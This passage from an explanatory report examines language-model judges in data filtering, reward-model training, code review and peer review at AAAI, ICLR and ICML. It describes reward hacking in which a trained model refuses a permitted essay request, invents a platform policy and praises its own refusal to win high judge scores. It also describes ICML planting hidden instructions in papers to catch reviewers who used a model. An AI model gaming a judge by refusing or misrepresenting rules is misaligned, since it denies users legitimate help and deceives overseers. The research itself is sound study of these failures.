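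Some of the gain may also come from choosing pages that resemble the tests. Penedo and colleagues told Llama to look for school-level knowledge, which is what ARC tests. They chose the threshold of 3 as the best compromise between scores on knowledge tests and scores on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, compared several filters. Ranking pages by their closeness to the test questions gave an average score of 53.8%, while a filter based on a Llama model's grades gave 51.3%. A filter that learned from sample questions and answers, without any grades, gave 51.4%, so the judge's grades were no more useful than the samples in this comparison.

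In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied filters trained to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web pages. The filters keep the pages they score as most likely to belong to the collection. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on ARC's easier questions for models trained on the filtered pages. But it often made the models worse at predicting the trusted texts, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

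This happens because such a filter ranks pages by how much more common their kind of text is in the trusted collection than on the web. Suppose science lessons make up 4% of the collection and 1% of the web, while personal advice makes up 10% of the collection and 5% of the web. The lessons are four times as common in the collection as on the web, and the advice only twice as common, so the filter ranks the lessons higher even though the collection contains more advice. It selects whatever is least like the ordinary web, which removes a lot of noise but doesn't reproduce the trusted collection.

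Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test for real differences in quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text does. They saw this effect in datasets they made by mixing clean and dirty documents, but not in the sets of pages that the filters selected. They conclude that these filters measure something closer to similarity in style or subject.

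The FineWeb-Edu filter favoured pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on the filtered pages had lower perplexity on Wikipedia and academic writing than the model trained without the filter, but higher perplexity on Reddit posts, general web text and tweets in African American English. If a developer used the model trained on the filtered pages as a judge, and it favoured low-perplexity text as many judges do, those last three kinds of writing would be at a disadvantage.

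### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much a page's presentation affects its grade. They had Qwen2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change only the presentation. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers then graded both versions.

| Filter | Average grade, original | Average grade, rewritten | Increase |
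|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the pages failed the usual threshold of 3 before rewriting and passed it afterward. This is a large effect, since only about 9% of the text in FineWeb passed originally. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test on 26 subject areas with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average grade rose in all of them. They warn that someone could use such rewriting to get propaganda into training data.

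If the information stayed the same, the filters partly measure how closely a page resembles an encyclopedia. But a rewritten page may also be better teaching material, because rewriting can remove clutter and clarify confusing sentences. The classifiers are built on a model that processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so removing a menu from the top of a page could also let them process more of its content.

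Gold and colleagues provide some evidence that rewriting makes pages more useful. They had Qwen3-8B rewrite German pages with grades between 1.5 and 2 as textbook passages or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten pages did as well as models trained on pages with original grades of at least 2 or 3. They didn't train a model on the original versions of the same pages, so we can't tell how much the rewriting helped. To test directly whether style misleads the filter, researchers could train one model on pages that pass only after rewriting and another on pages that pass in their original form, then check whether the first does worse.

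The problem comes partly from the large judge, not just from the small classifier that imitates it. When students graded 100 pages by the same criteria, their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose grades changed a lot after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary pages.

### Training a model to please a judge

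In the second use, a judge scores a model's answers during training. The model writes several answers to each request, and the software adjusts it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model may learn to write answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

To detect this, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used the small judges to train three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

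Most models trained by the judges that didn't reason eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. For models trained by 4B and 8B judges that reasoned, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the trained Llama model was getting high scores by refusing requests. Asked by a user for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a line that appeared to mark the end of the answer, praised its own refusal and quoted an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the answer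 a 9. The model consistently used this strategy in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about such answers, but it still failed to detect them.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the trained Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard requests. It had learned to add invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company would have been a stronger test of how widely such strategies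 work.

An ordinary rating study would not have predicted which judges could train a model whose answers the gold judge rated highly. The table shows how well four of the small judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a checklist for each request | 0.90 | Pleased only their own judge |
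| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Pleased only their own judge |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Also pleased the gold judge |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without that training | 0.85 | Pleased only their own judge |

The fixed set contained answers from ordinary models, which don't invent policies to justify a refusal. A judge can score such answers accurately and still misjudge the strange ones that a model learns to produce during training.

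No people rated the answers in the main experiment, though a reader can easily tell a refusal from an essay. The two Qwen trainees did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result may depend on the model. Heilig suggests that GPT-5 acquired its preference for literary nonsense from model judges, which would require a similar process. The experiment shows that such a process is possible, but not that it happened to GPT-5.

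### When the text enters the next corpus

These two uses could form a loop in which models trained to score well with judges write text that people post online, a filter grades that text highly, and the next model learns from it and becomes a judge. There is evidence for the separate steps. Liu and colleagues showed that a model in training adapts to its judge, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that machine rewriting helps pages pass a filter. Research on preference leakage found that judges favour models trained on the judges' own writing. But none of these studies followed the whole loop through several generations of large models, so its overall effect is still a conjecture.

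Researchers have measured simpler loops, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own output. The usual concern is model collapse, where each generation performs worse than the last. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round includes too little fresh human data. Rare kinds of writing are especially vulnerable. Suppose one text in 1,000 is in a certain dialect, and each generation learns from 1,000 texts by the previous one. The chance that a generation sees none of the dialect is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and after that the dialect can't return without new human writing. Real corpora are far larger, and according to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers are still studying the conditions under which collapse would occur in large-scale training.

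In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested whether reviewing the output prevents the decline. Four programming models each went through five rounds of writing programs and training on 5,000 of them. In one version, the programs weren't reviewed. In another, a fixed outside check accepted either programs that compiled (had valid grammar) or programs that weren't too short or repetitive. In the third, the model selected a quarter of its own programs, either by perplexity or by scoring them as good or bad. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a programming test, and includes only the better variant of each kind of review.

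| Model | Before | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got worse under every kind of review. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but self-review did best for three of the four models on the first test. On a second test, MBPP+, two of the four did best with no review. The outside checks were also weak, since a program can compile and still give wrong answers.

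Song and colleagues' explanation of how self-review can fail is stronger. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are good, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Good programs then make up 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, of the training set. If the reviewer comes to accept 90% of both kinds, the share falls back to 40%, as if there had been no review. In the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the programs chosen by self-review ran successfully, compared with 33.4% of unreviewed programs and 89.8% of those that passed the compile check. By this measure self-review did not improve the selection, so its better score on HumanEval+ is hard to explain. It may have selected for some other helpful feature.

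### What an outside check and fresh text change

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, in a simple statistical setting, repeatedly training a model on output approved by a checker moves the model's estimate towards the checker's. Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 6. If each round halves the distance between the two estimates, the model's estimate moves to 8.5, 9.75, 10.4 and 10.7. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows towards 1. A biased checker can therefore improve a model at first and then make it worse, and an experiment that stopped after two rounds would miss the decline.

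Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern of early gains that levelled off in a model that draws handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on its own output. When a checker trained on 60,000 real images selected the best output, the model's pictures became almost as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000. Without a checker, they deteriorated badly. Checkers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and some allowed the pictures to get worse. The good checker helped because it had information that the model lacked. A judge trained on much the same corpus as the model it checks may provide little new information.

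In a third experiment, a small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved and then levelled off, while without selection its score only fluctuated. The selection relied on human-written summaries in every round, so the result doesn't show that a model judge could do this alone. Yi and colleagues also point out that their theory assumes a single true answer, which may not exist for language.

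Developers can also keep old data instead of replacing it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) starts with verified examples, such as human data, and adds to them in every later round. A strong outside labeller answers the new questions, and each new model starts from the same base model instead of the previous round's, so a flaw in one round's model doesn't pass directly to the next.

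New human text can restore rare kinds of writing to the corpus only if it passes the filter. A filter like FineWeb-Edu's could reject a new essay in African American English for the same reasons that it rejected older ones. Admitting a random sample of human writing without grading it would keep such text in the corpus, but would also let in some of the advertisements and link lists that the filter is good at removing.

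## Use in conferences, publishing and software

When a conference or publisher uses a model judge on real submissions, authors have something to lose, and busy people decide how much attention to give the model. Field trials can show how those people respond, and a randomised trial can show whether the model changed any decisions. Such trials rarely show whether the decisions improved, because usually nobody finds out which texts were better. A publisher that rejects 900 of 1,000 manuscripts on a model's advice will see how the other 100 sell, but will seldom learn whether any of the rejected books were good.

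Three large AI conferences have tried models in different roles. The table shows what the model did at each and how acceptance rates compared.

| Conference | The model's role | Papers accepted with the model | Papers accepted in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | Reviewer: wrote a review of every paper | No comparison possible | No comparison group |
| ICLR 2025 | Adviser: suggested improvements to people's reviews | 32.3% | 30.8% |
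| ICML 2026 | Tool: helped reviewers read papers and polish their text | 26.5% | 27.0% |

Neither difference is statistically significant.

### AAAI-26: the model as reviewer

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues describe the AAAI-26 pilot in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, in which GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review. It assessed each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages, and could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI paid. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the model's review was labelled as AI-generated.

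The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, 2,009 of them about the model's reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the model's reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the model was more likely to make technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues. Authors favoured the model's reviews more strongly than committee members did. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the model judged novelty and significance poorly, which matches what Lu and colleagues found with finance papers.

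Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the model's reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the model had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and the responses cover at most 9% of the model's reviews. Respondents knew which reviews came from the model, so their opinions of AI in general may have affected their ratings. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, objects that the pilot does not address human reviewers' use of AI. If models wrote some of the "human" reviews, the survey partly compared one kind of machine review with another. Because every paper got a model review, nobody can tell how the conference's decisions would have differed without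 these reviews.

In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full multi-stage system found 63.9% of them, while a single prompt found 42.9%. The final reviews left out some errors that earlier stages had caught. For example, the significance stage caught 53.2% of significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%.

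### ICLR 2025: the model as adviser

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested a more limited use. Their system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each selected review together with the paper and sent the reviewer private suggestions. It asked for detail where a comment was vague, pointed to passages that might answer a question, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It did not add criticisms of its own. When one reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", the system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

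The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the system, since it excludes 3,521 selected reviews that received no suggestions, mostly because they were already good. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, more than twice the control group's.

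Reviewers adopted about 18% of the 69,836 suggestions, as counted by a model. Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so the result does not measure the average effect of offering suggestions.

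The system only clarified criticisms that reviewers had already made, so it is unsurprising that it had no clear effect on acceptance. It may still have helped authors, whose replies were 6% longer when their reviewer was in the selected group.

### ICML 2026: the model as a reviewer's tool

ICML 2026 had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and moved 1,686 of them, chosen at random, to the ban.

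The average score was 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive rule, and reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule. The researchers also randomly assigned some reviewers to one of the two rules and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores were again almost identical, and reviewers who could use a model wrote about 5.5% more.

When the researchers compared papers, the conference's area chairs rated review quality slightly higher under the permissive rule, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this gain, and the comparison within papers showed no gain. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded with useless text. A preference for length could also partly explain the 89% figure at ICLR, where revised reviews had grown by 80 words on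 average.

In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers reviewed under the ban, telling any model that read them to include two particular phrases in its output. This caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of their papers.

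The trial therefore measured the effect of the rule, which is smaller than the effect of using a model if many people ignored the rule. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used a model. If the rule changed what 69% of reviewers did (91.5% minus 22.5%), the effect of using a model is the effect of the rule divided by 0.69. The 95% confidence interval for the rule's effect on scores ran from about −0.07 to 0.07 points, so the interval for the effect of using a model would run from about −0.1 to 0.1.

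However, the detector Pangram classified 48.2% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. If that 12.8-percentage-point gap is the better measure of how many reviewers changed their behaviour, the interval widens to about half a point in either direction, which would be enough to decide many borderline papers. Neither figure is exact, because detectors make mistakes and can't detect whether someone used a model only to understand a paper.

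None of the three conferences has shown that its trial led it to accept better papers. The organisers could count the serious errors that readers find in the papers over several years, but fewer people would read the rejected papers and find their errors.

NeurIPS and another large conference, EMNLP, also set up reviewing experiments for 2026. Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (October 2026) reported that the two companies were developing a tool to relieve the strain of growing submissions. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported a pilot of labelled model reviews like AAAI's, though most of them wanted it to be optional for authors. Another 29.9% opposed any such reviews.

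### Publishers and the slush pile

Book publishers have met more resistance. In April 2024, Angry Robot, a British publisher of science fiction and fantasy, invited writers without agents to submit manuscripts for one week. Its announcement, *Open Submissions 2024* (2024), said that software called Storywise would use "a grading system" to sort the submissions and send each to a suitable editor. The publisher guaranteed that a person would open and read every submission. Cader's *Open Submissions, Closed to AI* (2024) reports that writers objected strongly to any use of AI in evaluating their work.

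Angry Robot dropped the plan after five hours, according to Astrolabe's *Angry Robot and Angry Writers*. The publisher, Eleanor Teasdale, told Astrolabe that Storywise would have checked things like genre and word count, but not quality. When asked whether the company's own staff would accept an AI's evaluation of their work, Teasdale replied, "We wouldn't." The episode shows how writers reacted to the idea, but not how well the software sorts manuscripts.

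Other companies do offer to judge quality. At the Frankfurt Book Fair, the Berlin company MyPoolitzer presented software that combines a language model with older methods of text analysis. It gives each manuscript a score from 0 to 100, based on style fit, genre fit, predicted reader rating and sales potential. The Bookseller's *Agents wary after MyPoolitzer launches AI-assisted submissions software at Frankfurt* quotes predictions from two agents, neither of whom reported a trial of the software. Cathryn Summerhayes, who represents the experimental novelist Rebecca Watson, thought such software would risk picking only what is "incredibly obvious". Laetitia Rutherford thought it would be more relevant to genre fiction than to literary writing.

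A similar product, Manuscript AI from the software company Trilogy, helps explain their worry. It measures the same four things. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trilogy Launches AI-Powered Manuscript Assessment Tool for Publishers*, it estimates sales by comparing a manuscript with bestsellers of the past 20 years, and it would mark down a thriller with long, flowery sentences because most successful thrillers don't have them. This kind of judge is designed to reward familiarity, which may suit a publisher looking for another conventional thriller but would put an original one at a disadvantage. Trilogy advises publishers not to rely on the scores alone.

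A publisher could test such a product by having editors read a random sample of manuscripts, including low-scoring ones, before they see the scores. The online magazine Mythaxis did something close to this. Its editor, Andrew Leon Hudson, read every story submitted over about a year, while software separately predicted which ones Hudson would accept. The magazine hoped to let the software edit an issue if its choices ever matched Hudson's closely enough. Mythaxis' *Editorial* (2023) gives the results for one round of 161 stories. (The three accepted stories are what remains after subtracting the other two groups.)

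| Hudson's decision | Stories | Software would have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Shortlisted, then rejected | 28 | 14 (50%) |
| Rejected without shortlisting | 130 | 56 (43%) |

The software accepted roughly the same share of every group, so its predictions gave Hudson almost no information. This is weak evidence about language models, because the software only compared statistics, such as how often a story used certain kinds of words. It also had little to learn from, since the magazine had published 99 stories and rejected about 2,000, according to Hudson's account of the experiment, *Artificial-Artificial Intelligence*. The design was sound, though, because Hudson's decisions did not depend on the predictions and covered the stories that the software would have rejected.

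Jane Friedman's *AI & the Slush Pile* describes the wider publishing trade as "Lots of Experimenting but No Implementation (Yet)". The Book Industry Study Group's session *AI & the Slush Pile* nonetheless offered authors tips on writing submissions that AI systems "will flag positively". If authors learn to do this, their scores will partly measure whether they have had this training.

Literary prizes have used software to find out who wrote a story, which is a separate question from how good it is. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that this prize for African writing now excludes AI-generated text, even if a person has edited it, and requires a writer's consent before anyone runs a detector on an entry. A month earlier, the latest winner's award had come under review because of a score from the detector Pangram, but the prize stood by the winner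 after an investigation.

### Code review in use

Software companies have gone further than publishers. Programmers can act on a model's comments, reply to them or ignore them. On open-source projects these responses are public, so researchers can study them on a large scale. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), for example, examines developers' responses to 54,713 comments by the tools Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 projects.

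The most common measure of AI code review is the share of comments that developers act on. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites two figures. At the appliance maker Beko, developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. At Google, programmers addressed 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying a model's suggested edit. The figures aren't comparable because Beko's model raised the concerns, while Google's proposed fixes for concerns that reviewers had raised.

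Neither figure measures how many defects the model caught or how many false alarms it raised. Suppose a model posts 100 comments and developers mark 74 as resolved. Of those 74, 30 might have led to the repair of a real defect and 24 to harmless rewording, while developers might have closed the other 20 just to clear the list. The resolution rate would be 74%, but only 30% of the comments would have led to a repair. The rate also leaves out every defect the model missed. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) uses a stricter measure, whether the code changed after a comment, but a programmer can also change correct code because of bad advice.

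Software companies could measure the benefit of model review directly by assigning it to a random half of proposed changes and counting the bugs that users later report in each half. This could work because faults in software often show up when people use it, whereas publishers can't see how readers would have received a novel they rejected.

Meanwhile, human reviewers are writing fewer comments per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its starting level for changes that used AI, and to 46% for those with no sign of it. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If people had kept writing the same number of comments, this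 increase would have reduced the rate to about 35% of its starting level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before on far more code. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the decline doesn't necessarily mean people are leaving the work to model reviewers.

### Objections to using model judges

One objection is that nobody is accountable for a model's mistakes. Some ICML reviewers who had avoided models called relying on them an "abdication of responsibility". The conference responded by holding reviewers responsible for every word they submitted, whatever tools they used. Among reviewers who had used a model, 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, though 11.1% felt less ownership of the review as a result. This approach works when a person submits the review, but at AAAI-26 no reviewer vouched for the model's text, so the organisers who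 ran the system and the committee members who made the decisions were responsible.

Another objection concerns confidentiality. An unpublished manuscript may contain ideas that a competitor could use, and authors may not want a company to train models on it. OpenAI agreed with AAAI-26 to keep no record of the papers or the reviews, and Mythaxis ran its software on its own computers. Such arrangements protect confidentiality if everyone keeps to them, but an author can't easily check. Angry Robot promised that Storywise would delete each submission once an editor had made a decision, but according to Astrolabe, Storywise's own website said that it kept manuscripts "for a period". Authors have no such protection when a reviewer breaks the rules and pastes their paper into a chatbot.

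The objection that writers have a right to a human reader is the hardest to answer, because it concerns what people owe each other and more accurate models would not resolve it. Of the 609 ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 11.8% said that reviewing is a job for people however capable the models are, as did 22.0% of the 82 area chairs who gave reasons. One reviewer thought it only fair to read other people's papers personally, since the reviewer would want the same from them.

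Supporters of model judges can reply that many writers don't have a human reader now. Before 2024, Angry Robot had fallen so far behind on submissions that it told authors to treat silence as a rejection. A model that sorts the pile might get some of these writers a reader, if editors still open the low-scoring manuscripts. Even then, an editor who sees a low score first may read less generously. Hiding the score until the editor has formed an opinion would be safer, but it would save less time.

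Conferences can also let authors choose whether their reviewers may use a language model. At ICML 2026, authors required reviewers who used no model for 29.4% of main-track papers. Other authors may have wanted the same but not asked for it, because anyone who required the ban also had to be willing to review under it.
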